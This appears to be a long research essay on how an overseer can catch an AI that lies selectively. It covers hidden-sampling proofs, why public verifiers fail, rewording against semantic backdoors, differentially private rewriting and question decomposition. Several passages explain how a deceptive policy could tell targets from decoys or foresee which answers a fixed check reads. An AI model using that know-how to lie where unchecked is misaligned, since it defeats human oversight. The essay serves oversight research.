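In the protocols so far, the overseer chooses her checks after the model has fixed its answers, so the two have to interact. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) want a model to keep a short proof of everything it has done, which it updates after each step and can hand over at any time. The overseer must therefore choose her checks before the model starts, and she hides her choice with a *private key*.

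In *hidden sampling*, she begins by picking random positions in the future list of questions and answers. She publishes parameters that depend on these positions but don't reveal them to anyone with limited computing power. The model uses the parameters to build its proof. With the private key, she can extract the answers at her chosen positions from the proof and compare them with the oracle's. She makes λ/ε checks, where λ sets the level of security, so λ = 128 and ε = 0.2 give 640 checks.

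She may not know in advance how long the computation will be. If she chose positions from a list of a million and the model asked only 50 questions, she would probably check nothing. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore prepare separate samples for lists of up to 2, 4, 8, 16 questions and so on. She uses the sample whose range is within a factor of two of the actual number of questions.

Such a short proof can't contain the full list, so it isn't obvious that a false result must come with many wrong answers. Goldwasser and Kalai score each possible state of the computation by the smallest number of wrong answers needed to reach it. The score starts at 0 and rises only with a wrong answer, by at most 1 each time. If the computation is robust, a false result has a score of at least ε times the number of questions. They use this to show that each check catches a cheating model with probability about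 ε or more, even though the extracted pieces may not form one consistent history.

The guarantee covers a model that has the public parameters but not the key. As with Chung and colleagues' decoys, an overseer may gradually reveal which positions she checks if she lets the model see which of its proofs she rejects.

### Why a published check can fail

With a private key, only the people who hold it can check the proof, so auditors and users might prefer a fixed public procedure that anyone can run. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that for robust computations in general, no such procedure can be reliable while making few queries to the oracle.

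Their counterexample uses a table with a very large number of rows, each with 1,001 entries that are 0 or 1. The input x names a row, and the computation outputs whether most of that row's entries are 1. The verifier is deterministic, has no secrets and reads at most 64 entries.

If every entry in a table is 1, an honest prover can produce a valid proof that row x has a majority of 1s. Anyone can run the verifier on this proof in advance and see which 64 entries it reads. If the other 937 entries in the row are then changed to 0, the majority becomes 0, but the verifier reads the same 64 ones and still accepts the proof. Robustness doesn't prevent this because, although the false claim would require at least 437 wrong answers (44% of the row), they are all in entries the verifier doesn't read.

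This argument relies on changing the table after seeing the proof, but a real oracle's answers exist before anyone publishes the parameters. Goldwasser and Kalai avoid this problem in two steps.

The parameters are shorter than the input, so every possible set of parameters can have its own row. For each set, the entries the verifier would read are worked out in advance, and the row is filled in accordingly. Once the actual parameters are public, the cheating prover chooses the row for those parameters.

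The verifier might also read entries in other rows, and would behave differently if it found unexpected zeros there. So only about 1 row in 128, chosen at random, is changed. There is at least a 1 in 256 chance that the cheating prover's row is changed and none of the other rows the verifier reads are. This is far too high for a proof system, which needs a negligible chance of error.

The result depends on several conditions:

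- The verifier is public and deterministic.
- It asks the oracle far fewer questions than the computation does.
- The public parameters are shorter than the input, and whoever creates them doesn't consult the oracle.
- The prover may choose the input after seeing the parameters.

The argument holds for a proof of any length, but it doesn't apply to a verifier who makes random choices. For example, if the model hands over its full list of answers, she can pick entries to check at random. But if an overseer publishes a fixed checklist, the model can identify in advance which answers need to be honest.

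Goldwasser and Kalai's other solution is for the oracle to sign each answer digitally. Anyone can then verify the proof without asking the oracle anything, even if the result depends on every answer. If an inspector signs her verdict on each of the 400 joints, a model can't change a verdict without forging her signature. The signature shows that the verdict is hers, but she could still be mistaken.

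### Who supplies the true answers

All of these protocols need someone who can obtain the true answer at the points they check. With signed answers, the inspector must supply every answer the computation uses. In the other protocols, the overseer needs far fewer answers, but she must be able to get one for any question her coin tosses select.

Even a few checks can take a lot of work if the answers are human judgements. Guan and colleagues assume an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question, but people don't always do that. The debate protocol that Holland and colleagues restate allows answers to vary, but the judge then has to estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly. The number of repetitions depends on K, a measure of how sensitive the final result is to errors in individual steps. Even if K is 1, the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in a reported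 probability, and the protocol requires more than 19 million samples.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the overseer has a description of the whole computation but is too weak to carry it out herself. They leave open what to do about tasks that nobody knows how to perform. An engineer with a million photographs of welds can use these protocols if an expert can judge any single photograph. If she wants to know whether a new steel will last a century, and no expert can answer that or the smaller questions it depends on, she has nothing to compare the model's answers with.

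## Why a paraphrase still shows what it asks

An engineer who wants an AI's opinion of a soil survey can't turn the survey into points on a line, and she may have no expert to supply true answers for spot checks. The obvious thing to try is rewording. A second model could rewrite every question, target and decoy alike, before the AI sees it. But a short argument suggests that this won't prevent selective lying:

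1. The policy decides whether to lie from what a question means.
2. A paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, since otherwise its answer would be no use.
3. A model that can answer the paraphrase has worked out that meaning.
4. The policy therefore recognises the target however she words it.

This argument does not apply to a random self-reduction, because A asks different questions, such as the logarithm of 8 instead of the logarithm of 9, and works out her own answer from the replies.

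The conclusion also holds only if targets differ from decoys in meaning. If both have the same mix of meanings, the policy can interpret every question correctly and still have no basis for choosing when to lie. Rewording both in the same way cannot raise δ, because a policy that saw the originals could reword them itself. The reduction in δ depends on how much of the difference between targets and decoys lies in the wording. In the deadline example, rewriting "by Friday" as "before the weekend" leaves δ at 0.3.

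### Policies that react to wording

Some policies do depend on a prompt's wording. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, call a backdoor *syntactically triggered* if particular tokens set it off, and *semantically triggered* if the meaning of the input does. To plant a semantic trigger, an attacker can collect many prompts about one politician and have a strong model answer them under an instruction to be negative. The attacker then trains the target model on the prompts and answers without the instruction. The prompts only need to share a topic.

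Rewording can disable a trigger that consists of a rare phrase. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) tested this by translating inputs into French and back before a backdoored model classified them. The two tasks were judging whether a film review was positive and how two sentences were logically related.

| Task | Trigger success before and after | Accuracy before and after |
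|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% → 42.2% | 95.3% → 85.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 100% → 22.5% | 84.3% → 79.2% |

The translation defeated most of the attacks, but it also lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because it sometimes lost the point of a sentence.

A paraphraser can also copy the trigger into the new wording. In an example from *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the trigger was an emoji in a request for advice on designing algorithms. A 72-billion-parameter model reworded the request but kept the emoji, which still set off the backdoor.

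Even when an attacker trains a model to react to a fixed trigger phrase, the model may also react to similar phrases. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports that a model trained to react to "Give your honest opinion" also reacted at high rates when "truthful", "sincere" or "candid" replaced "honest".

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found something similar for bad behaviour in general. He trained a model on harmful medical advice, always with an instruction to answer between tags marked "start" and "end". He then asked it unrelated open-ended questions, such as what it would do as a world leader. It gave harmful or hostile answers 21.8% of the time with the original instruction, 11.2% and 10.0% with two rewordings, and less than 0.2% without any such instruction. Another model had learned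 to misbehave when told to begin with "it looks like a duck". It misbehaved 17.5% of the time with that phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck".

Saxena concludes that the models respond to meaning. The evidence is suggestive, but both rewordings of the first instruction kept the two tag names, and every variant of the second kept the word "duck". Describing a duck without using the word would have been a better test. The rewordings of the tag instruction also roughly halved the bad behaviour, so they would have helped an overseer somewhat.

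An overseer worries most about a policy that lies when lying benefits it. Exact wording is a poor way for such a policy to decide when to lie, because it gains the same from approving a bad bridge whether the question says "opens on Monday" or "will carry traffic from next week". If it noticed only one of these phrases, it would miss many opportunities to gain by lying.

Rewording is more useful for hiding who wrote a question. If the engineer writes the targets herself and has a model generate the decoys, an AI might tell them apart by style alone. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured how much of this difference a paraphraser removes, using five paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 machine texts. It used *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing. AUROC fell from 0.95 on the original texts to 0.81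 on the paraphrases.

Much of the difference still remains, since no detector can reach an AUROC of 0.81 unless δ is at least 0.38. The detector also may not use all the information in the paraphrases. *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) trained a model to recover the original wording from a paraphrase. Combined with a test for whether a text was a paraphrase, the model improved the AUROC of seven detectors by an average of 22%. Its only input was the paraphrase, so the clues to authorship must have survived there.

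### How much can come out of a question

A rewrite doesn't have to preserve every detail to be useful. *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (Igamberdiev and Habernal, 2023) gives the example of a request to fly from Denver to Los Angeles on Thursday, which might become a request for flights to California this week. Either version would help to train a program that recognises flight enquiries, but the traveller would need the original to get the right ticket.

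An overseer can leave a detail out of a question if the answer doesn't depend on it. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the main beam of the Mill Lane footbridge, which opens on Monday, can carry 19 kilonewtons per metre over a span of 20.6 metres. The beam fails if the bending moment at its middle exceeds 1,000 kilonewton-metres. For an evenly loaded beam resting on two supports, this moment is the load per metre times the square of the span, divided by 8. The result is 19 × 20.6² / 8, or about 1,008 kilonewton-metres, so the beam is not strong enough.

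She can change the question in several ways:

- She removes the name and the opening date. The answer is still no.
- She calls it a beam that holds up pipes in a factory. The answer is still no.
- She triples both the load and the strength, to 57 and 3,000. The moment triples too, to about 3,024, and the answer is still no.
- She rounds the span to 20 metres. The moment is now 950, and the answer changes to yes.
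- She leaves out the strength of the beam. The question no longer has an answer.

The first three changes hide a good deal, including the fact that the beam belongs to a bridge. She could even leave out the span and ask for the longest one the beam can safely cross. The AI would reply 20.52 metres, and she would compare this with 20.6 herself. This question has a different meaning but still gets her the answer she needs, so it is an exception to the claim that a useful rewrite must keep the meaning.

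But she knows which details are safe to change only because she knows the formula, and with the formula she hardly needs the AI. She has no formula for the soil survey, so she might remove the name of the firm that carried it out, even though the firm's record of careless work is the best reason to distrust the survey.

Some details both identify the target and determine the answer, such as the new steel that set the real bridge apart from the old designs. Replacing it with an older grade would hide the target, but then the AI would be judging a different bridge.

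### Answering without knowing the stakes

A model can answer whether 1,008 is more than 1,000 without being told that the question concerns a bridge. To answer correctly, it needs the facts that settle the answer, which may not include who is asking or what will happen next. That weakens the argument, because the policy's goal is to lie about questions with particular consequences. But the facts that settle the answer can still be the ones the asker wants to keep secret.

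*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a company whose AI has designed a drug. A prospective partner wants evidence that the molecule binds to its target in the body, but the company wants to keep the structure secret. A laboratory can test any molecule, but the request must include the molecule's structure, so the partner can't ask whether the drug binds without knowing the secret.

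Chiesa and colleagues prove that no general protocol avoids this, even if the partner is allowed to spend much longer checking than the original computation took. Their simplified model uses a huge table of random bits. Each row stands for a possible molecule, each column for a test, and a 0 means the molecule passes. The company claims that some row is all zeros.

Suppose no such row exists. A cheating company can pick a row at random and behave exactly as an honest company would if that row were all zeros. The partner can tell the difference only by looking up an entry in that row, and the lookup identifies the row. A partner who reliably catches cheats must therefore look in the right row, so when the company is honest, the partner learns the molecule's identity.

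If the laboratory signs its results, the partner does not need to ask. The company can instead prove that it holds signed results showing what it claims, without revealing the molecule.

Their concern is secrecy from the verifier, the party checking the claim. The laboratory sees every query in both cases, and an AI answering an overseer's questions is in the laboratory's position. Signatures don't hide the molecule from the laboratory, and neither does rewording, since a different name still refers to the same structure.

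The laboratory does not need to know why anyone wants the test. It could receive the company's best candidate among a hundred abandoned ones and test them all the same way. Whether an AI could do the same depends on what it can infer. A program that only predicts binding might process the candidate and the rejects identically. A general language model might recognise that a structure resembles a known nerve agent, or that it improves on a drug already on sale, and guess why someone is asking about it.

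### Putting a number on partial hiding

A rewriter could hide more by choosing its output at random, so that different questions sometimes come out the same. *Local differential privacy* sets a limit on how much such an output can reveal. It requires that for any two texts x and y, and any output z,

P(z | x) ≤ e^ε × P(z | y).

P(z | x) is the probability that x comes out as z. "Local" means that the user rewrites the text before sending it, so she doesn't have to trust whoever receives it. At ε = 0, the output reveals nothing about the input. (The symbol is the usual one and has nothing to do with the error rates that earlier sections called ε.)

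This limits selective lying. If the policy lies with probability ℓ(z) when it receives z, its lying rate on x is the sum of P(z | x) × ℓ(z) over all outputs z. Each term is at most e^ε times the matching term for y, so the same holds for the sums. The lying rates on any two questions therefore differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

A limit on the ratio is in one way stronger than a limit on the difference, because it rules out a policy that lies about some targets but never about a decoy. At ε = 1, a policy that lies about 1% of decoys can lie about at most 2.7% of targets. At ε = 10, however, a policy could lie about every target and only one decoy in 22,000. The overseer would then need about 66,000 decoys to have a 95% chance of catching it.

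A small ε also limits how useful the answers can be. Take two questions, x with the true answer "yes" and y with the true answer "no", and suppose an honest AI is right with probability p on each. It says "yes" with probability p for x and 1 − p for y. Its answer depends only on z, so the same rule applies:

p ≤ e^ε × (1 − p), which means p ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Lying rates differ by a factor of at most | Right answers, at most |
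|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20 | 95.3% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.995% |

The two columns rise together because, if the AI reliably answers "yes" for x and "no" for y, its answer also shows which one the overseer asked. An overseer who takes the AI's answer at face value cannot avoid this trade-off, though a querier with a random self-reduction can.

She could give each of several copies of the AI a fresh rewrite. If each copy is right 73% of the time and they can't communicate, the majority answer from 21 copies is right about 99% of the time. But if one copy sees all 21 rewrites, the values of ε add up to 21, and the permitted factor rises to about 1.3 billion.

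Local differential privacy is stronger than an overseer needs, because it makes every text hard to tell apart from every other, including a question about a bridge from a recipe for soup. She only needs the targets to look like the decoys, and her decoys can include both safe and unsafe bridges. Igamberdiev and Habernal suggest a similar relaxation, in which a rewriter hides a text only among others from the same dataset. They expect this to need much less noise, with protection that depends on the size of the dataset.

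### What private rewriting costs

Igamberdiev and Habernal's system, DP-BART, converts a text into a list of numbers, limits their size, adds random noise and generates a new text from the result. They tried values of ε from 10 to 2,500. To see how much useful content survived, they trained classifiers on the rewritten texts and tested them on original texts. They scored the classifiers with F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

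On Snips, a collection of seven kinds of short user requests, classifiers trained on the original texts scored 0.98. At ε = 500, the best version of DP-BART scored 0.65, and an older system scored below 0.15. On Amazon reviews, the best version scored 0.82 at ε = 250 and 0.33 at ε = 100. With two equally common kinds of review, a classifier that always gave the same answer would also score 0.33.

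At ε = 250, the permitted factor e^ε has 109 digits, so the guarantee places no practical limit on selective lying. Igamberdiev and Habernal call the bound very weak and say that even their lowest ε is too high for real use. They blame the requirement to hide any text among all other possible texts. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible texts of 20 words.

This test is less strict than an overseer needs. A classifier can learn from thousands of garbled reviews as long as the good ones still tend to look different from the bad ones. The engineer needs the answer for one particular bridge, and rounding the bridge's span was enough to reverse that answer.

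The guarantee is only an upper limit, and a text may reveal much less. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) tested six rewriting methods by giving a language model a rewritten text and two possible originals and asking it to pick the right one. If the model picks correctly 73% of the time, for example, ε is at least 1.

The same nominal ε gave very different results. At a nominal ε of 1,000, a token-by-token method returned a customer's comment almost word for word, including her plea not to share her name, while DP-BART turned the same comment into a garbled sentence about the White House. One reason for such differences is that ε covers a whole sentence in some methods and a single token in others. At ε = 1 per token, a 20-token question has a total ε of 20, which permits a factor of about 485 million.

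DP-BART and one other method kept the observer's guesses close to chance, even at a nominal ε of 1,000 or more, but the rewritten texts lost most of their usefulness. The noise also didn't always provide the protection. Li and colleagues could match the noisy lists of numbers to the originals almost perfectly when they compared them directly. The information was lost in the step that turned the numbers back into text, and the theory doesn't establish how much that step will hide.

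A rewrite can lose the details needed to answer a question and still reveal what the question was about. One method turned a request for flights from Indianapolis to Seattle, Washington, into "moving from india to salt washing". The rewrite names neither city, but the language model still picked the original request over an unrelated question as its source.

Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025), in *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting*, found that rewriting methods without a formal privacy guarantee preserved more of the text's usefulness than methods that add noise, but protected privacy less well in tests.

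### Recovering the original from a rewrite

Language models have made it easier to undo a rewrite. In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) randomly replaced words in 284 short Wikipedia passages with others of similar meaning, then asked several models to restore the originals. In a passage about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest, the rewrite had replaced Copenhagen with Lewisham and Denmark with the Netherlands. GPT-4 restored both names.

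With ε = 12 per word, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered at least one of the hidden names, dates or other details in 94.0% of passages, and GPT-4o did so in 91.2%. Pang and colleagues assumed that the models had seen the passages in training, which wouldn't be true of an unpublished bridge design. The attack also had little effect when ε was small.

In the second method, ChatGPT paraphrased whole passages with some added randomness. The attack recovered fewer hidden details, mainly because the paraphrases had hidden so few. The Eurovision paraphrase still named the city, the country, the winning song and its singer.

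Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, tested whether models could use context to recover the gist of texts that had been rewritten word by word. They showed a model three texts before and after rewriting, then asked it to restore others. Yelp reviews rewritten with ε = 1 per word scored 0.42 for similarity in meaning to the originals, and GPT-4o-mini's restored versions scored 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match.

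However, the restored reviews were harder to trace to their authors. A classifier trained on suitably altered reviews identified the correct author out of ten 82.9% of the time before restoration and 68.6% afterward. GPT-4o-mini had restored part of each review's meaning but replaced the author's style with its own. An overseer who paraphrases with a language model should likewise expect the paraphrase to lose some of her style but keep the subject of her question clear.

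*On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024) uses probability to calculate an attacker's best possible guess at each original word, first from its replacement alone and then from the surrounding words as well. The second calculation matters for questions because a rewriter that treats each word separately leaves clues in the rest of the sentence. If "bridge" becomes "building" but the spans, piers and river remain, the original word is easy to guess.

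### Matching paraphrases by meaning

An observer can recognise a question it has seen before without restoring the original wording. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, showed this for texts written by AI. Detectors of the time often missed paraphrased texts. Krishna and colleagues proposed that the company running a model store everything the model writes and search the collection for passages with a similar meaning. This method found paraphrases that the other detectors missed.

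An AI with a record of earlier questions could use the same method, so ten copies of one bridge design would still stand out even if the engineer worded each one differently.

Repeated rewording can make this kind of search much less accurate. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a later finding that five rounds of paraphrasing can reduce the accuracy of retrieval by 75%. According to the survey, it is unclear whether the texts kept their meaning. If the meaning changed, an overseer using this method would be getting answers to a different question. Otherwise, a better search might still find the match.

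## What the pieces of a decomposed question reveal

An overseer who can't hide a question by rewording it could try *decomposition*, which means splitting the question into sub-questions, asking the AI each one in a separate conversation, and combining the answers. She hopes that no single sub-question contains enough of the original for the AI to recognise it.

The line scheme for multiplication also turns one question into several, but each query is a random point that gives no hint of what A wants to know. In ordinary decomposition, the overseer picks each sub-question because its answer helps settle the main question, so the two usually have something visible in common.

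### A bank in six pieces

A regulator wants to know whether Calder Bank, an invented lender, is insolvent, and she suspects that her AI would cover for it. The bank's accounts show £30 billion of loans, £12 billion of bonds and £4 billion of cash, against debts of £43 billion. On paper it is £3 billion ahead. But some borrowers won't repay, and the bonds have lost value because new ones pay more interest. She asks six sub-questions:

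1. How much does Calder Bank owe, according to these accounts? (£43 billion.) The question contains the bank's name.
2. A lender has £30 billion of loans on offices and shops in the north of England. How much will it never get back? (£0.6 billion.) There is no name, but few lenders fit the description.
3. What bonds and cash does the bank in this extract hold? (£12 billion and £4 billion.) She has deleted the name, but the figures match the published accounts.
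4. Is a bank insolvent if it owes more than its assets are worth but can still pay withdrawals? (Yes, by one common test.) This shows the subject.
5. What is a £100 bond that pays 1% a year for ten years worth when new bonds pay 4%? (£75.67.) Thousands of people might ask this.
6. Is 30 − 0.6 + 12 × 0.7567 + 4 more than 43? (No, it is 42.48.) This looks like any other sum.

The bank is therefore insolvent by about half a billion pounds.

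How much does one piece tell the AI? Suppose the regulator repeats the whole check 100 times with fresh copies, and that the AI has 100,000 conversations in the same period, including hers. Of these, 600 belong to the Calder check. Before a copy reads its question, the probability that it is part of the check is 0.6%. Afterwards, Bayes' rule gives

P(check | question) = (0.006 × 1/6) / (0.006 × 1/6 + 0.994 × q),

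where q is the share of other conversations that contain a similar question. If 25 other people ask what Calder owes, q is 25/99,400, or about 0.00025, and the probability rises to 80%. Counting gives the same result, since 100 of the 125 conversations with that question are the regulator's. The table uses made-up numbers for the other five.

| Sub-question | Similar questions from other people | Probability that it belongs to the check |
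|---|---|---|
| 1. Calder's debts | 25 | 80% |
| 2. Northern property loans | 100 | 50% |
| 3. Extract without a name | 300 | 25% |
| 4. Meaning of insolvency | 900 | 10% |
| 5. Bond price | 4,900 | 2% |
| 6. Sum | 9,900 | 1% |

The last row assumes the AI sees only a sum. If it knows Calder's accounts, it may recognise 30, 12, 4 and 43. If only one other conversation contained those figures, the probability would be 99%.

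A policy that lies only when it is at least half sure could lie about either of the first two pieces. If it gives Calder's debts as £42 billion, or says that every northern borrower will repay, the bank will wrongly appear solvent. The regulator's protection therefore depends on her most revealing sub-question. However, the calculation assumes an ideal observer, and models that see only one piece of a larger task often fail to notice what the task is.

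### Content inherited from the main question

The regulator can remove some of the clues. She could read Calder's debts from the accounts herself instead of asking the first sub-question. She could also replace the second with "What share of loans on northern offices and shops do borrowers fail to repay?" and multiply the answer, 2%, by £30 billion herself. If 1,900 other people ask something similar, the probability for that piece falls from 50% to 5%.

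But 2% is an average for the region, and as with the soil survey, she removed a detail that matters. If Calder lent only to its safest customers and will lose just 0.2%, its assets are worth £43.02 billion and it is solvent.

### Pieces that occur together

Sub-questions that look harmless one at a time can identify the main question when seen together. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is checking Calder and asks about northern property loans, the meaning of insolvency and the price of a bond. Among the other customers, 0.3% ask about the loans, 1% about insolvency and 5% about the bond. An AI that sees only the loan question can be 25% sure that the customer is checking Calder, compared with 9% for the insolvency question and 2% for the bond question. If it sees all three from the same customer, and the other customers' interests in these topics are independent, it can be more than 99.8% sure.

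Interests aren't independent. Anyone who asks about insolvency is more likely than average to ask about bonds. But even if other customers ask all three questions 100 times as often as independence implies, the probability is still 87%, and none of the three questions names the bank.

In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches for use in research, replacing each user's name with a number. Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, reported that this user had made hundreds of searches over three months, on subjects from "numb fingers" to "60 single men". According to the passage quoted in *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006), the user had also searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people called Arnold, and homes sold in a particular subdivision. Together, these searches led to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow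 in Lilburn.

A search for landscapers in Lilburn could have come from anyone in the town, but AOL attached a user number to every search, and that number linked this one to the surname. An account name could link the regulator's sub-questions in the same way, so splitting the question also depends on the queried AIs not communicating with each other.

Splitting a question across separate conversations may not hide it if the developer later trains the AI on the transcripts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that no single training document contains. They trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained some random error. After training, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average, with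 no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. When asked to pick a typical food from the city's country, it gave the right option a 57% probability against alternatives from neighbouring countries.

In another test, the training data consisted of individual coin flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% takes at least 122 flips with 90% confidence. Treutlein and colleagues asked each model about its coin's bias and could tell from the probabilities it gave which coin it had trained on, in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

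The models were unreliable, especially when the hidden fact was complicated, and Treutlein and colleagues thought models of that time were unlikely to do this where it mattered for safety. Their experiments also used about 5,000 examples for each city. Six sub-questions about a bank, asked once and included in a huge training set, would leave a much fainter trace, although a check the regulator runs weekly for years might not. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

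When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt, it essentially failed to work out the cities or the coins. But they didn't let it reason in writing first, and GPT-4 did better in early trials, so it would be unwise to rely on this result and let a current model see several pieces at once.

Later work has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a result by Betley and colleagues that models can describe a behaviour after training only on examples of it. It also cites evidence that models absorb more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when other training data indicates which sources are reliable. None of these experiments tested whether a model can work out an overseer's main question from old sub-questions.

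### Whoever combines the answers sees the question

Somebody has to turn the six answers into a verdict on Calder. If the regulator gives that job to another copy of the AI, that copy receives the main question along with the six answers, and it can report that the bank is solvent regardless of what the others found. Splitting the question carries the same risk, because a copy that chooses the sub-questions has to know what they are for and could leave out the bonds.

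The overseer can do both jobs herself. This is easy for Calder, who already knows that solvency means comparing assets with debts. It is much harder for the engineer with her soil survey. She could ask separate copies whether a reading is unusual for clay, how often drilling firms make mistakes and how deep the foundations should go, but she wanted the AI to judge what the answers mean together. An overseer who combines the answers herself has to do more work to keep the question hidden, and probably the most work on the questions she most needs help with.

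In *iterated amplification*, a training method proposed for tasks too large for a person to judge, people break up the tasks at first. As OpenAI describes it, they start by showing the AI how to do very small tasks, such as deciding whether one line of a log file is suspicious. They then break slightly larger tasks into pieces the AI can already handle, and combine the results. The solutions help train the AI on the larger tasks. The method isn't meant to hide the larger task from the AI, and it wouldn't do so for long, because an AI that has learned the task receives it whole.

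### Proposals that rely on small pieces

Some alignment researchers have wanted to keep each piece small for a different reason, to protect the agent that receives it from manipulation. In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano worries about an *attack*, a sequence of messages that makes a normally cooperative agent stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might persuade him to sabotage a project, and it would persuade ten copies of him just as well. *Security amplification* means combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. If each member receives only a small, simple piece of a message, that piece may be too small to contain an attack.

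This works only if the pieces really are simpler than the whole. Christiano measures the complexity of a query Q by how unlikely it is to turn up when somebody picks queries at random:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is its probability. Half the time, the random process picks a larger query and then one of the N sub-queries that would come up in answering it. "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. Because it has so many possible parents, it is more likely to turn up than any one of them, and therefore simpler.

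The argument fails if a sub-query makes one parent too likely. Christiano requires that no parent account for more than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all possible parents, where N is the number of sub-queries. With 16 sub-queries the limit is 1/32, so each must leave out about five bits of information about its parent (one bit halves the possibilities). For the regulator's six pieces, the limit is 1/12, or about 8%. Only the bond price and the sum meet this limit, and the sum does so only if the AI doesn't recognise the figures.

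So Christiano needs roughly what the overseer needs, although he assumes well-meaning agents and she doesn't. He also acknowledges that the analysis is provisional and that his definition of complexity can't be the right one.

Christiano's suggested method, *meta-execution*, replaces parts of a message with pointers. An agent might see only "Is [A] more than [B]?", where A and B stand for other messages. The agent can open either message or ask another copy of itself a question about it. A cooperative agent can often do its job without opening much, but a dishonest one could open everything, so for the regulator's purpose someone else would have to control what the agent can open. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution couldn't provide security amplification on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

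Christiano credits Wei Dai with an objection about skills that people can't break into parts. Someone who has learned to translate French may be unable to explain how she does it. If no translator is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group can only suggest looking the words up in a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss. He hopes that a large enough group of such limited agents could still solve most problems by using outside information, but he doesn't know whether it could.

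A group can also behave badly even when every member behaves well. One member might answer "What does the user want?" and another "What would best achieve that?", and together they could set off a ruthless plan that neither intended. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* makes this point with the thought experiment in which people shuffle pieces of paper by rule and together hold a conversation in Chinese. None of them understands Chinese, but the system as a whole might. Good intentions might similarly be lost when many agents work together.

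The thought experiment applies even more directly to hiding. No member of the group knows the main question, but the group as a whole may process it completely. If the members can pass messages, some pattern in those messages and the final answer could both depend on whether the bank is Calder.

The research organisation Ought studied decomposed questions under the name *factored cognition*. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving hard problems with small contributions from people "who don't know the big picture". For example, a person might have 15 minutes to answer a question, with help from 100 fast copies of themselves, each of whom has 100 helpers too. Ought wanted to record how people reason in such small steps so that machines could learn to imitate it. It treated the helpers' ignorance as a limitation to work around and was not trying to keep a secret from them.

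Ought (2020) ran an experiment that shows the drawbacks of this ignorance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements.

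Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the most favourable rule for combining the judges' estimates, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose that rule after seeing the results. Under another reasonable rule, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

Some of the judges' mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review showed that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation made this clear. An overseer who cuts a question into pieces small enough to hide it may often lose this kind of context.

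### False pieces among the real ones

A user who can't make her sub-questions uninformative could hide them in a crowd. Mai, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusionPrompt*, designed a system for people who want to use an online language model without revealing private details to the company that runs it:

1. A small model on the user's own computer splits her prompt into sub-prompts.
2. Another model writes fake versions of each by changing the private details. "What are the responsibilities of software engineers?" might become the same question about school teachers.
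3. She sends the real and fake sub-prompts to the online model.
4. She throws away the replies to the fakes, and a third local model combines the rest.

Three thresholds set the level of privacy. The details in a fake may have a similarity in meaning of at most λ to the real ones. A real detail may make up at most a share μ of the alternatives in its place, even for an observer who already knows the other details in the same sub-prompt. Each fake must score at least ρ for realism, on a scale where 4 means perfectly fluent.

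The allowance for what the observer already knows makes splitting worthwhile. Suppose a prompt contains three private details and μ is 1/15. If the user doesn't split it, she needs to send every combination of 15 values per detail, or 15³ = 3,375 prompts. If she can split it into three sub-prompts with one detail each, she needs only 3 × 15 = 45. In tests, splitting cut the cost of the queries by an average factor of 3.3 when μ was 1/10 and 18.2 when it was 1/50.

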